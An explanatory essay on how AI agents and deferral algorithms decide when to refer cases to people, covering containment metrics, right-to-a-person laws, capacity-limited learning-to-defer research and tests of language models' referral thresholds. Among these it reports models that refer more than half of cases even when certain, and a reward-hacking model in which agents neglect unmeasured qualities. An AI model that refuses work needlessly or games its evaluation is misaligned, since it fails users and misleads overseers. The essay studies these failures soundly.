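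The headline automated resolution rate counts conversations that Zendesk doesn't bill for. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that since May 2026 the rate has included contained conversations as well as those that pass the check, and warns that it may rise as a result. Suppose 450 of 1,000 conversations pass the check and 250 are contained. The rate would rise from 45 to 70 percent without any change in the AI agent's performance. The dashboard shows the two kinds separately, so a manager can still find the 45 percent.

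Some definitions of containment are stricter. Google Cloud's *Virtual agent platform* lists abandoned, partially resolved and successfully resolved conversations as separate outcomes. *What is containment rate in a contact center*, from Parloa, which sells AI agents, counts a contact as contained only if the customer completed the task. Containment rates from different companies may therefore measure different things.

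### What payment per resolution rewards

Suppose a customer asks Fin a difficult question, and Fin has an answer that satisfies 30 percent of the people who ask that question. Another 30 percent leave unsatisfied without replying, and 40 percent ask for a person. Giving the answer earns Intercom an expected 0.6 × $0.99, or about $0.59. Handing the customer over at once under the standard settings earns nothing.

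Under the cost-based rule, the gatekeeper weighs the cost of a referral against the expected cost of a wrong decision. With Fin, the customer and the company that uses it bear the cost of a wrong answer. Intercom loses a fee when Fin refers a question and pays nothing extra when Fin is wrong, so on the fee alone Intercom does at least as well if Fin tries every question.

Charging for every conversation could be worse than charging per resolution, because the vendor earns as much from useless answers as from good ones. A fee per resolution gives it a reason to improve its answers. A vendor whose answers annoy people may also lose the contract. By default, Intercom's Fin hands customers to a person if they ask for one or show frustration, and the company doesn't charge for these handovers.

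Under its price list, Intercom charges the same $0.99 when Fin follows a client company's procedure that ends by handing the customer to a person. An airline could write such a procedure for bereaved customers, and Intercom would lose no money when Fin referred them. This works for difficult topics that the airline has thought of in advance.

An AI agent has no wage, but its developers adjust it until it scores well. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to that process. In its model, the agent divides limited effort between qualities that its evaluation covers and qualities it doesn't. A number λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the evaluation, rather than the real goal, drives the agent's behaviour. Suppose one quality is measured and another isn't, each has a true value of 1, and the evaluation gives the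 measured one a weight of 1. The agent then acts as if the measured quality were worth λ + (1 − λ) = 1 and the unmeasured one 1 − λ.

With λ = 0.5, the AI agent gives the unmeasured quality half as much weight as the measured one. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the best split for the real goal is 50–50, but the agent puts 80 percent of its effort into the measured quality. For a customer-service agent scored on resolutions, the unmeasured quality could be recognising when a customer needs a person. Wang and Huang call the distortion inevitable, but they assume λ is above zero. Their proof doesn't establish how large λ is for any real system, and a small λ would make the distortion small.

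### 80 percent contained, at most 65 percent helped

Suppose 1,000 customers contact an AI agent and 800 never reach a person, giving a containment rate of 80 percent. If 150 of the 800 gave up, the agent helped at most 650 customers, or 65 percent. The true number may be lower, because some of the 650 may have left satisfied with a wrong answer.

Now suppose the company moves the option to speak to a person to the bottom of a menu. Half of the 200 customers who used to reach a person can't find it and give up.

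| | Option easy to find | Option hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who never reach a person | 800 | 900 |
| Containment rate | 80% | 90% |
| Customers who give up | 150 | 250 |
| Helped by the AI agent, at most | 650 | 650 |
| Helped by a person, at most | 200 | 100 |
| Helped in total, at most | 850 | 750 |

The containment rate rises by ten points even though the AI agent helps no more customers than before, and a manager with a containment target would see only the higher rate.

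The company could detect the 150 customers who gave up by using a below-threshold test, which here means reading a random sample of contained conversations. A sample of 200 from the original 800 should include about 38 of them. Zendesk's check does something similar automatically for every silent customer, but the text of a conversation can't show whether a promised refund arrived. The company could find that out by asking some customers a few days later.

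A breakdown of transfers by reason is more useful than a single rate. Microsoft separates transfers that a business rule requires, such as for a payment above $25,000, from those that follow repeated failures and those the customer requests. If a company hides the option to speak to a person, transfers requested by customers should fall while those required by a rule stay the same.

These checks all work less well for an unsettled value question. A woman asks an airline's AI agent for a refund on a ticket she bought to visit her sister, who has since died. The agent correctly and politely tells her that the fare rules don't allow one, and she leaves. Under Intercom's definition, this would be an assumed resolution, and a language model reviewing the conversation might well pass it because the answer was accurate. But the rules don't settle whether the airline should make an exception, and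 nobody at the airline has considered it.

### The case for containment

Companies have a good argument that most customers don't need a person. Someone who wants a new password would usually rather get it in a minute than wait in a queue. Bain & Company estimates that as many as 70 percent of calls to banks' contact centres are avoidable and better handled by digital channels. That figure may be high, since Bain advises banks on this, but the argument works with a lower one. An analyst quoted in CX Today's *US Senators Propose Bill to Mandate the Right to Human Customer Service* found that US consumers who need help value speed, clarity and control most.

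Containment can also help the customers who do need a person. If 700 of 1,000 calls are routine and take an adviser 5 minutes each, software that answers them well frees 3,500 minutes, enough for almost 12 extra minutes on each of the other 300 calls if the company keeps its advisers. If it cuts adviser time by 3,500 minutes instead, those 300 customers get no more time than before, and customers whose difficult calls looked routine lose the chance to speak to a person.

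### The right to ask for a person

Some lawmakers have let the customer decide whether to deal with a person. Spain's Law 10/2025 refers to a duty to provide service by a person rather than by automatic means when a customer asks for it (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025). The law covers basic services such as energy, water, transport and post. It also covers other companies that sell to consumers in Spain if they have at least 250 employees, a turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. Sector-specific rules take priority for banks and telecoms companies.

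The law came into force on 28 December 2025. Its preamble mentions six months for companies to adapt, but Monlex (2026), a law firm, says the transitional provision gives them twelve, until 28 December 2026. Monlex advises companies to let customers move from a bot to a person at any point, including the start.

Spain also requires companies to answer calls in under three minutes on average. Clifford Chance's *Los servicios de atención al cliente* (2026) explains that a call counts as answered once the caller can state the reason for it and ask for personal attention. Under that definition, a machine that picks up immediately and offers a person seems to meet the target, however long the caller then waits for the person. A company can also meet the target while some callers wait much longer than three minutes. If nine callers wait one minute and the tenth waits 20, the average is 2.9 minutes.

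In the United States, the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, a bill in Congress, would create a similar right. Companies would have to tell customers at the start of a contact if they are dealing with an AI system or with someone abroad, according to the National Law Review. These customers could ask for a person in the United States, and companies would certify their compliance to the Federal Trade Commission each year. The bill is partly about jobs, and would also require call-centre work under federal contracts to be done in the country, according to the Office of Senator Gallego's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section* (2025). In May 2026 the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026) still described the bill as a proposal, alongside new and pending chatbot laws in states such as New York.

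A right to ask for a person adds a trigger for referral that doesn't depend on the AI agent's confidence or the vendor's fee. It helps customers who know that the answer was wrong or useless. But the woman with the airline ticket will use it only if she suspects that a person might decide differently, and the AI agent has just told her the rule accurately. If she does ask, she may reach a first-line adviser who can't waive the fare rule and loses points for transferring her to somebody who can.

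## Deferral algorithms that take a workload limit as an input

In most of the cases so far, managers adjusted a threshold or a scorecard until the referrals fitted the workload they had in mind. Some algorithms take the workload limit as an input and select which cases to refer within it. This avoids some of the mistakes people make when they adjust thresholds by hand, but the result then depends heavily on the system's estimate of what goes wrong when it doesn't refer a case.

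### Training a model to refer

These algorithms come from learning to defer, a field in which engineers train a system both to decide cases and to choose which ones go to a person. Training penalises the system whenever the final answer is wrong, even if the person gave it. If the system is right 70 percent of the time on some kind of case and the person only 60 percent, the system learns to keep those cases. If it is right 95 percent of the time and the person 99 percent, it learns to refer them. A rule that refers cases when the system's confidence is below 90 percent would instead refer the first kind and keep the second.

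*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to train such a system. In the single-stage version, engineers train two parts together, one that decides and one that refers. In the two-stage version, they train the deciding part first, freeze it, and then train the referring part to choose between the deciding part and the available experts.

A system that is penalised only for errors would send an excellent specialist almost everything. To prevent this, engineers have to add a penalty for each referral, a limit on the reviewer's workload, or both.

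### What a minute of reviewing is worth

Let L be the expected loss if the system decides a case alone, c the ordinary cost of a referral, and t the minutes a review takes. Referring the case saves L − c. If reviewers have unlimited time, the system should refer whenever L > c, which is the cost-based rule.

If reviewers have a fixed number of minutes, the system should use them where they save the most. It ranks cases by saving per minute, (L − c)/t, and refers from the top until the time runs out. Let m be the saving per minute of the last cases that fit. The system then refers a case when (L − c)/t is greater than m, or

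L > c + m × t.

Economists call m a shadow price. It is the value of one more minute of reviewing, and it is zero when reviewers have time to spare. (The rule is exact only if the last case fits the remaining minutes, but the error is small when there are many cases.)

Suppose an AI system answers residents' requests for a housing association, and a human officer has 370 minutes a day for referrals. Each referral has an ordinary cost of 2. All figures in this example are invented.

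| Type of request | Requests a day | Loss if the system decides (L) | Minutes to review (t) | Saved per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing errors | 60 | 12 | 2 | 5 |
| Exceptions to a rule | 10 | 62 | 20 | 3 |
| Unclear repair requests | 150 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Disputed moving-out dates | 10 | 22 | 20 | 1 |

The billing errors take 120 minutes and the exceptions take 200, which leaves 50 minutes for 25 of the repair requests. One more minute would go to another repair request, so m is 2. A two-minute case reaches the officer only if its L is at least 2 + 2 × 2 = 6, and a 20-minute case only if its L is at least 2 + 2 × 20 = 42.

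Even under the best possible rule, a case that takes longer to review must therefore save more to be referred. The system is right to decide the disputes about moving-out dates itself, although a wrong decision on one does nearly four times as much damage as a wrong decision on a repair. Reviewing one dispute would save 20, but the officer can save 40 in the same time by reviewing ten repair requests.

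### When the estimated loss is too low

The exceptions are the requests most likely to raise unsettled value questions. For example, a resident with depression asks to keep a dog in a building that doesn't allow pets, and a neighbour has an allergy. Part of the loss of 62 comes from letting software decide such a question without review by anyone entitled to decide it.

Suppose the system's estimate leaves that part out and counts only the chance that the officer would reverse its answer and the cost of correcting it. The estimate might then be 30 instead of 62. This omission would do no harm if reviewing time were unlimited, because 30 is still far above the ordinary referral cost of 2. But the time limit raises the threshold for a 20-minute case to 42, so the system decides all ten exceptions itself and gives the officer another 100 repair requests.

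The number of referrals rises from 95 a day to 185. The true saving falls from 1,300 to 1,100, but the system's estimate of the saving rises from 980 to 1,100, so its dashboard would show an improvement. This is a Goodhart effect, like the one in the earlier example of low-effort referrals. The system maximises estimated savings per minute, so it leaves out slow cases whose value it underestimates.

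The size of the queue can't distinguish this mistake from the correct decision to keep the moving-out disputes, but a below-threshold test of the slow cases would.

### Overloaded queues delay every answer

The best argument for including workload in the rule is that a referral is useless if the answer comes too late. Lykouris and Weng (2024) believed that their paper, *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, was the first to add limited reviewing capacity to learning to defer. In their model, software decides whether to leave up each new post on a platform and whether to send it to human reviewers, who always judge correctly. A wrong decision does harm in every period until a reviewer corrects it or people stop viewing the post, so L is the expected harm per period multiplied by the post's lifetime. Reviewing speeds also differ, since a text may be quicker to check than a video. For a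 steady flow of posts, their benchmark for the best use of reviewers gives the rule above, with c equal to zero.

They compare two simple policies in an example where one post arrives every period and a review takes two periods on average. If software decides everything, reviewers sit idle and nobody corrects its mistakes. If every post goes to the reviewers, the queue grows by about one post every two periods. A post that arrives in period 100 then waits about 100 periods, and one that arrives in period 1,000 waits about 1,000. If people view a post for only 100 periods, every post after the first 100 or so is reviewed after people have stopped viewing it.

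Lykouris and Weng's algorithm instead decides whether to queue a post for human review by multiplying the loss from leaving it unreviewed by a small constant and comparing the result with the number of similar posts already waiting. With their constant, a lifetime of 100 periods and a loss of 1 per period, it queues a post only if no more than 10 others are waiting. Queued posts then wait roughly 20 periods, and software alone decides the rest.

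*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models that answer questions. A model answers each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agree is its confidence score. The system refers a question when the expected cost of an error is greater than the cost of a referral, including the extra wait it causes for later questions. As the queue gets longer, the system refers fewer questions.

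One simulation varied how quickly the expert worked. In it, the system referred a question to the expert when the model's expected accuracy on that question was below a threshold.

| Chance that the expert finishes a review each round | Average threshold | Final answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.27 | 77% |
| 40% | 0.51 | 84% |
| 60% | 0.66 | 91% |
| 100% | 0.88 | 99% |

The model alone would have been right 68 percent of the time. With an expert who finishes every review immediately, the threshold is 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875, the same as the cost-based rule gives for a referral cost of 0.25 and an error cost of 2. With the slowest expert, the system keeps questions that the model gets right only 30 percent of the time, because referring them would delay others.

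Saketos and colleagues tested algorithms on mathematics problems and medical exam questions. They measured regret, the extra loss compared with a policy given the model's accuracy at each confidence level from the start. In eight of nine tests, algorithms that ignored the queue until it was full had 24 to 450 times the regret of the best version that took the queue into account.

Saketos and colleagues assume that all questions take the same average time to review, so their system does not penalise questions that are slow to review. They note that experts may also take longer on questions the model is unsure about. If so, their method underestimates the congestion these questions cause. Correcting the estimate would restore the higher threshold for referring questions that take long to review.

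### A share that works as both a cap and a floor

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, set a fixed share of cases for each decision-maker. One of their examples is a hospital that gives 90 percent of tasks to a model and 10 percent to a human expert. They enforce the shares with a "virtual queue", a running count of how far each decision-maker is above its share. The system multiplies each count by a penalty, usually 0.5, subtracts the result from that decision-maker's predicted accuracy, and gives the case to whichever scores higher.

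If the model's share is 90 percent and the person's is 10 percent, each case that goes to the person adds 0.9 to the person's count and subtracts 0.9 from the model's. Each case that goes to the model adds 0.1 to the model's count and subtracts 0.1 from the person's. Neither count can fall below zero. If both counts start at zero and the person takes the first case, the person gets the second only if predicted to be more than 45 percentage points more accurate than the model. This threshold drops by ten points with each case the model takes. If the model takes the next nine cases, the person gets the tenth unless the model is predicted to be more than 45 points more accurate.

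If two hard cases arrive together, the model will probably decide the second. After a run of easy cases, the person gets one that the model could have handled. The counts act as a constantly updated estimate of the shadow price, which can become negative when the person has had too little to do. The shadow price applies per case, not per minute, so a 40-minute review uses up no more of the person's share than a two-minute one.

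A larger penalty keeps the shares closer to their targets in the short run. With a penalty of 5, the first bar would be 450 points, which is more than any possible difference in accuracy. When Wu and colleagues used this penalty on images of possible tumours, the system did little better than assigning the images at random.

In all eight datasets, their method with the usual penalty made fewer errors than random assignment with the same shares, by 0.6 to 10.7 percentage points. In the only dataset that used a real person's answers, the reduction was 1.3 to 4.2 points. Random assignment is a weak comparison, since few organisations choose referrals at random.

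*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) sets separate upper and lower limits on the share of cases referred to a reviewer who gets tired. The simulated reviewer improves over the first few cases and then gets worse with each further one. The system takes into account the current image and how many the reviewer has already seen. Training applies a growing penalty if the system refers more than the upper limit or less than the lower one. For example, to have the AI decide about 40 percent of cases, the paper sets the limits at 55 and 65 percent referred.

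The method, which tracks reviewer fatigue, beat four earlier methods on all four image collections. On the largest, its accuracy averaged over all referral rates was 74.0 percent, compared with 71.0 percent for the best earlier method. Its advantage was five points when the reviewer tired quickly and less than one point when the reviewer stayed sharp, as one would expect if the advantage comes from tracking fatigue.

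The floor can force the system to refer cases that don't need a person. If only 30 of the 100 images in a session need one and the floor is 55, at least 25 referrals are unnecessary, and they tire the reviewer. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a fatigue curve from an older study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' success at recalling the right women fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 readings. If that decline were steady, 25 extra cases would lower the reviewer's success rate on later cases by about three percentage points. The system could limit the effect by leaving unnecessary referrals until the end of the session, but it doesn't know how many hard cases are still to come. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method also treats every case as equally tiring, though painful dilemmas are presumably more tiring than easy images.

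A floor can keep reviewers in practice, and it guarantees a supply of human answers that the system can learn from.

### Mistakes that never reach a reviewer

That supply matters because a system usually gets a human answer only for the cases it refers, a problem researchers call selective feedback. The system therefore learns a lot about cases above its referral threshold and nothing about those below it.

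Suppose residents of the housing association start asking to put security cameras in shared hallways. Some neighbours would feel safer and others would feel watched, and the association has no policy. A review would take 20 minutes, so the bar for referral is 42. The system estimates the loss from deciding alone at 40, when it is really 100, and refuses every request itself. The officer never sees one, so the estimate is still 40 after a thousand requests, and an underestimate like this can last indefinitely. Overestimates get corrected because they lead to reviews. If the system had estimated a loss of 60 for a kind of request where the true figure was 10, the officer would have reviewed several, and the estimate would have come down.

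Lykouris and Weng prove that this can happen even to an algorithm designed to explore. In their example, half of text posts and 95 percent of videos are harmful, but people view each video for only a small fraction of the time they view each text post. The algorithm favours kinds of post it is uncertain about when it decides what to queue for review. But reviewers work on the kind with the longest queue, which is always text, so they almost certainly never review a video. The algorithm therefore gets no evidence that videos are harmful and leaves them all up.

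Lykouris and Weng's remedy is a second queue that holds one post at a time. A post qualifies if the algorithm has too little data to determine whether posts of its kind are harmful on average, and reviewers take it before any other. Each of these reviews delays one that would have done more immediate good. The total loss stays modest because the algorithm stops adding posts of a kind once it has enough data on them, so the number of these reviews needed grows only with the logarithm of the running time. Lykouris and Weng prefer this to setting aside some reviewers only to label posts, which they say can waste capacity when the flow of posts changes.

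Saketos and colleagues instead use a pessimistic system, which assumes the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with the reviews so far. It therefore refers questions at any confidence level with few reviews. In a run of 100,000 questions, the model has to get 40 out of 40 reviewed answers right at a given confidence level before the system will assume it is 70 percent accurate there. None of those 40 answers needed correction, and each confidence level needs its own reviews. In one test on medical exam questions, the pessimistic version had a regret of 100, compared with 2,237 for a version that used its current best estimate.

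Neither remedy would necessarily refer the hallway camera request to a person. Lykouris and Weng's algorithm would have to identify it as a new kind of request. Saketos and colleagues' rule uses only the confidence score, not the question. If the model refuses the camera request 20 times out of 20, the request goes into the top confidence level, where the model may have a good record from questions about rent and rubbish collection.

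Wu and colleagues' fixed shares guarantee each side some cases, so the system keeps learning about both. In their tests, a version that explored deliberately did no better than one that didn't. They also assume that the right answer becomes known after every case, including those the model decided. That may be true when a biopsy follows, but the housing association never learns the right answer about cameras.

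### What random sampling costs

Engineers can also build below-threshold testing into the algorithm by having it refer to people a random sample of the cases it would otherwise have kept, so nobody has to recognise a new kind of case in advance.

Suppose the system keeps 10,000 requests a month and 50 of them are about cameras. If it refers 1 percent of these requests at random, the officer has about a 39 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of seeing at least one camera request in a month. Raising the chance to 95 percent requires referring about 5.8 percent, or 580 requests. At five minutes each, that is 48 hours of work, most of it spent confirming that the system was right.

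Sampling near the threshold takes much less time. If 1,000 of the 10,000 requests score just below the threshold and all 50 camera requests are among them, a 5.8 percent sample of those 1,000 takes less than five hours. But like U.S. Bank's tests, such a sample can't find a kind of case the system has scored far too low.

A mixture of the two needs a correction, because cases near the threshold are more likely to be selected. DeSalvo and colleagues use the standard correction, which weights each sampled case by one divided by its probability of selection. If the system samples 10 percent of requests near the threshold and 1 percent of those with lower scores, and the officer finds four missed referrals in the first group and one in the second, the estimated total is 4 × 10 + 1 × 100 = 140. The estimate is correct on average, but a single find in the second group changes it by 100, so one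 month's figure is unreliable.

DeSalvo and colleagues developed their method for a different purpose, to reduce the number of expert queries during training. Training normally requires every expert's answer to every example. They instead asked at most one randomly chosen expert about each example, which cut queries to below 40 percent of the usual number without losing accuracy. They already knew the right answers and only needed to learn how good each expert was.

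### Tests with an answer key

All of these methods count a referral as a success if it leads to a correct answer. The mathematics problems and medical exam questions have answer keys, but elsewhere the researchers had to decide what counted as correct. For two of their image collections, Zhang and colleagues used the majority vote of three pathologists or of eight annotators. The simulated reviewer was as likely to agree with a five-to-three verdict as with a unanimous one, so a system scores no higher for detecting that people disagree.

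Without an answer key, what the system learns depends on who reviews the requests. If one officer answers every camera request, the system can learn to predict her answers. Its measured error then falls towards zero, L falls with it, and the referrals stop. That is fine if the association has authorised her to set its policy on cameras. If she was just the person on duty, the system has turned one officer's opinion into a rule, despite its low measured error.

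If officers with different views take turns, the system can't predict who will answer, so its estimate of L stays high and it keeps referring the requests. This failure to learn the answer is useful because it shows that the association hasn't settled the question.

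## Language-model agents deciding when to ask a person

Engineers can look up the threshold of a deferral algorithm. An agent built on a language model, meaning a program that carries out tasks such as approving loans or removing comments, usually has no explicit threshold. It gets instructions in ordinary language, and whether it acts or asks a person depends on how the model responds to those instructions. Engineers therefore have to infer its threshold by observing when it acts and when it asks.

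DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who proved the cost-based rule described earlier, did this for eight models from four families. They chose four kinds of decision for which they had records of what people had actually done:

- whether a hotel guest would cancel a booking
- whether a lender would approve a loan
- whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic
- which of two films a user would rate higher

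### Measuring a threshold that nobody set

Each trial had two steps. In the first, the model read a case and a hint about how predictable such cases were, for example that lenders had approved 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700, then made a prediction and gave its reason in one sentence. In the second, the researchers showed the model its prediction and asked it to act on the prediction or pass the case to a person.

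Different hints came with different levels of accuracy, so the researchers could plot the share of cases a model referred against how often its predictions were right. They fitted a straight line and defined the model's implied threshold as the accuracy at which it referred half the cases.

The basic prompt didn't include costs, so no threshold was wrong in itself. But each threshold implies how bad a mistake is compared with a referral. Under the cost-based rule, a threshold of t is right if a mistake is 1/(1 − t) times as bad as a referral. The last column of the table shows this ratio.

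| Model | Implied threshold | Cost of a mistake, in referrals, that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

According to the fitted lines, the last two models would refer more than half of their cases even if they were certain to be right, which no cost ratio can justify. A straight line is a rough summary, though, because some models' referral rates went up and down as accuracy rose. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. Newer models have since replaced several of these, so the exact figures matter less than the differences between them.

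The models also overestimated their own accuracy more often than not. The researchers inferred each estimate by measuring the referral rate without the hint, then finding which accuracy level in the hint had produced the same rate. The estimate was higher than the model's real accuracy in 201 of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80 percent, close to its real accuracy of 78 percent, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low for some groups of loan applications and up to 27 points too high for some groups of comments.

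### Prompts and training

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong decision is four times as bad as a referral, which makes 75 percent confidence the best threshold for acting. They also tried letting the models reason for longer before answering. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between acting and referring.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
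|---|---|---|
| Basic | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen3.5-9B the costs barely helped unless it also reasoned about them. When it reasoned without being told the costs, its predictions were more accurate, but it referred too few cases.

The researchers got better results by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost of a mistake, and compare the result with the cost of a referral. The trained model chose correctly almost every time, even on film ratings, which were left out of the training.

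This success depended on the hint. Without it, the model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75 and 85 percent, and used it in the same arithmetic. When the penalty for a mistake was four times that for a referral, it chose correctly only 48 to 68 percent of the time. The training had taught it to use a known error rate but not to estimate one. A company using such a model would have to supply the error rates from its own records.

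### Adjusting a prompt until the referral rate looks right

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 loan applications and 1,000 comments. It is right about 90 percent of the loans and 70 percent of the comments. A mistake counts as a loss of 4 and a referral as a loss of 1, so the agent should again refer cases where its chance of being right is below 75 percent. That means deciding the loans and referring the comments. But like GPT-5-mini, it underestimates its accuracy on loans, at 60 percent, and overestimates its accuracy on comments, at 90 percent. Its deployer expects about half the cases to need a person, and rewrites the prompt until the agent refers half.

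| What the agent refers | Referral rate | Cost of referrals | Cost of mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments only | 50% | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 |
| Loans only | 50% | 1,000 | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| Nothing | 0% | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Everything | 100% | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

The deployer gets the outcome in the second row, where the referral rate is exactly what it should be but the total cost is higher than if the agent had never referred anything. Making the agent more or less cautious can't produce the outcome in the first row, because the agent's estimate for loans is lower than its estimate for comments at every setting.

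Shaikh (2026) proves a limit on this kind of loss in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*. If the threshold is set where acting and referring cost the same, the extra cost per case is at most the cost of a mistake multiplied by the average error in the estimated chance of success. In the example, the limit is 4 × 0.25 = 1 per case, and the actual extra cost is 0.4.

The deployer could find the problem by checking accuracy and referrals separately for loans and comments. They would need to repeat the check whenever the model changed, even within one family. For example, someone who tuned a prompt for GPT-5-nano and then switched to GPT-5-mini would be using a model whose implied threshold was 38 points lower.

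### Dilemmas that people disagree about

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested six of the models on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. The models referred between 68 and 100 percent of these, with or without a hint. The researchers think the models recognised the uncertainty of ethical dilemmas.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the models could tell divisive dilemmas from ones on which nearly everyone agrees. A model that refers 98 percent of them is hardly distinguishing between them. A car about to kill someone is also more obviously an ethical dilemma than a tenant's request to keep a dog, and the prompt explicitly asked whether to refer the dilemma.

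Other studies found models more decisive than people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked people and models which patient should receive a kidney. People often declined to choose when the considerations were closely balanced, while the models showed little hesitation. The researchers suspected that the models had no way to express indecision, so they added one, but people still expressed indecision more broadly.

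In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 1,618 personal dilemmas from an online advice forum, along with 51,776 verdicts from its users on whether the behaviour was acceptable. They put each dilemma to a model as many times as there were human verdicts, then compared the shares of "acceptable" answers. The shares were close where people agreed. Where people split almost evenly, the shares differed by about 34 percentage points for the GPT models, which often gave the same verdict on a dilemma nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

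A trigger that asks a model the same question repeatedly and refers it to a person if the answers vary can miss questions on which people disagree. If people split 50 to 50 and the model's share is 34 points away, the model gives the same answer 84 percent of the time, so a trigger that refers anything below 80 percent agreement would let the model decide. Russo and colleagues tested models that are several generations old, so newer ones may do better.

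### Predicting disagreement instead of error

An alternative is to train the trigger on how much people disagree. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024) did this in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, using about 316,000 comments from a news-commenting platform for training and 39,000 for testing. At least ten people had rated each comment as toxic or not.

The method has four steps. The first gives each comment a disagreement score,

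d = 1 − 2 × |a − 0.5|,

where a is the share of raters who called it toxic. A unanimous comment scores 0, an 80–20 split scores 0.4 and an even split scores 1.

In the second step, a single neural network learns to predict both the majority label and the disagreement score from the text. The third step measures how far off the predicted scores tend to be on comments held back from training, then puts a range around each prediction that should contain the true score 90 percent of the time. Finally, a moderator chooses a cut-off, and the system refers a comment if the top of its range reaches the cut-off or if the network can't rule out either label.

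The researchers set the disagreement part of the trigger to catch 85 percent of the ambiguous comments. At that setting, the best versions of their main models also flagged about 56 percent of the unambiguous ones. That is a lot of false alarms, but flagging comments by an ordinary toxicity classifier's uncertainty could catch at most about 45 percent of the ambiguous ones.

### When moderators' time sets the cut-off

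Suppose a platform receives 10,000 comments a day and 2,000 of them are ambiguous. At the 85 percent setting, the system flags 1,700 of those and about 4,480 others. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites an estimate that platform moderators handle 600 to 800 items a day. At 700 each, the 6,180 flagged comments would take about nine moderators.

If the platform has only three moderators, it can raise the cut-off until the system flags 2,100 comments. This is better than lowering the threshold of a confidence score, because moderators still see the comments with the highest predicted disagreement. But the cut-off also defines what counts as disagreement. At 0.6, the system looks for comments on which at least 30 percent of raters differ from the majority, and at 0.8 it looks for at least 40 percent. If the platform raises the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.8, it in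 effect decides that a 30 percent minority no longer justifies a review, only because it has three moderators instead of nine.

That minority may be important. If a comment insults a small religious group, the 30 percent who call it toxic could include every rater who belongs to the group. The vote count would be the same if 30 percent of raters had been careless.

A moderator who reviews 700 comments in an eight-hour day has about 41 seconds for each, so a daily quota would discourage careful reading even if the trigger selected the right comments.

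### Five perspectives on one post

Human ratings are expensive, so Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, simulate the disagreement. They give one language model five prompts, each focused on one of harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each resulting agent decides whether to keep or remove a post and gives its reasons. Software then measures how similar the reasons are.

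The system counts the agents as agreeing if at least four give the same verdict, so a disagreement is always a 3–2 split. The researchers are most interested in splits where the agents give similar reasons. They suggest that these agents have understood the post in the same way but weigh the same considerations differently, as people with different values might.

They tested the method on 1,000 posts from a collection of hate-speech ratings, trying to identify the quarter on which human raters disagreed most. The method's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged posts that were divisive with the share of divisive posts that were flagged, was 0.59. A single agent's stated confidence scored 0.47, and the five votes without the reasons scored 0.50. Flagging every post would score 0.40, only slightly worse than using stated confidence.

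The evidence that similar reasons indicate a conflict of values is weaker. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) reports an earlier test on 600 posts, with human disagreement measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Disagreement averaged 0.78 for the 76 posts where agents split but gave similar reasons, and 0.75 for the 382 posts where they split and gave different reasons. The paper's default rules send the first group to a person, but look for more context or hold another round of discussion for the second. So most of the posts that divided people would not go straight to a person.

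The same paper includes a rule for busy periods. If the risk is low and a referral would add too much to reviewers' workload, the system accepts the majority verdict even when the agents have split over similar reasons. This openly lets workload override the referral trigger. One advantage over a manager quietly moving a threshold is that the system has already labelled these posts as contested, so it could count how many it decided by a 3–2 vote.

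The five agents may also share blind spots, because they are the same model with different instructions. Russo and colleagues found that the ten values models mentioned most often in their reasons made up 82 percent of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35 percent for people's own top ten. An objection that the model rarely makes may not come up under any of the five prompts.

### Varying how many cases get a second opinion

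No published study seems to have varied a referral budget and measured whether the value questions referred were the contested ones. The closest substitute is a simulation in *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system for volunteer Reddit moderators. The system predicts how each moderator would rule on a post and recommends a panel when they would probably disagree.

In the simulation, one randomly chosen rater judged each comment. Some comments then got a second opinion, with a third to break a tie. The researchers gradually increased the share of comments that got extra opinions and recorded how often the final decision matched the majority of all the raters and how many disagreements were revealed.

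In a large collection of comments with five toxicity ratings each, the best method for choosing which comments went to a panel was nearly as consistent as sending them all, once it had sent just over 30 percent. In a smaller, more realistic set, where paid participants applied a debate forum's actual rule against rudeness, it had to send about 60 percent. On that set, the model correctly predicted whether a comment would divide people 62 percent of the time, the same as human raters.

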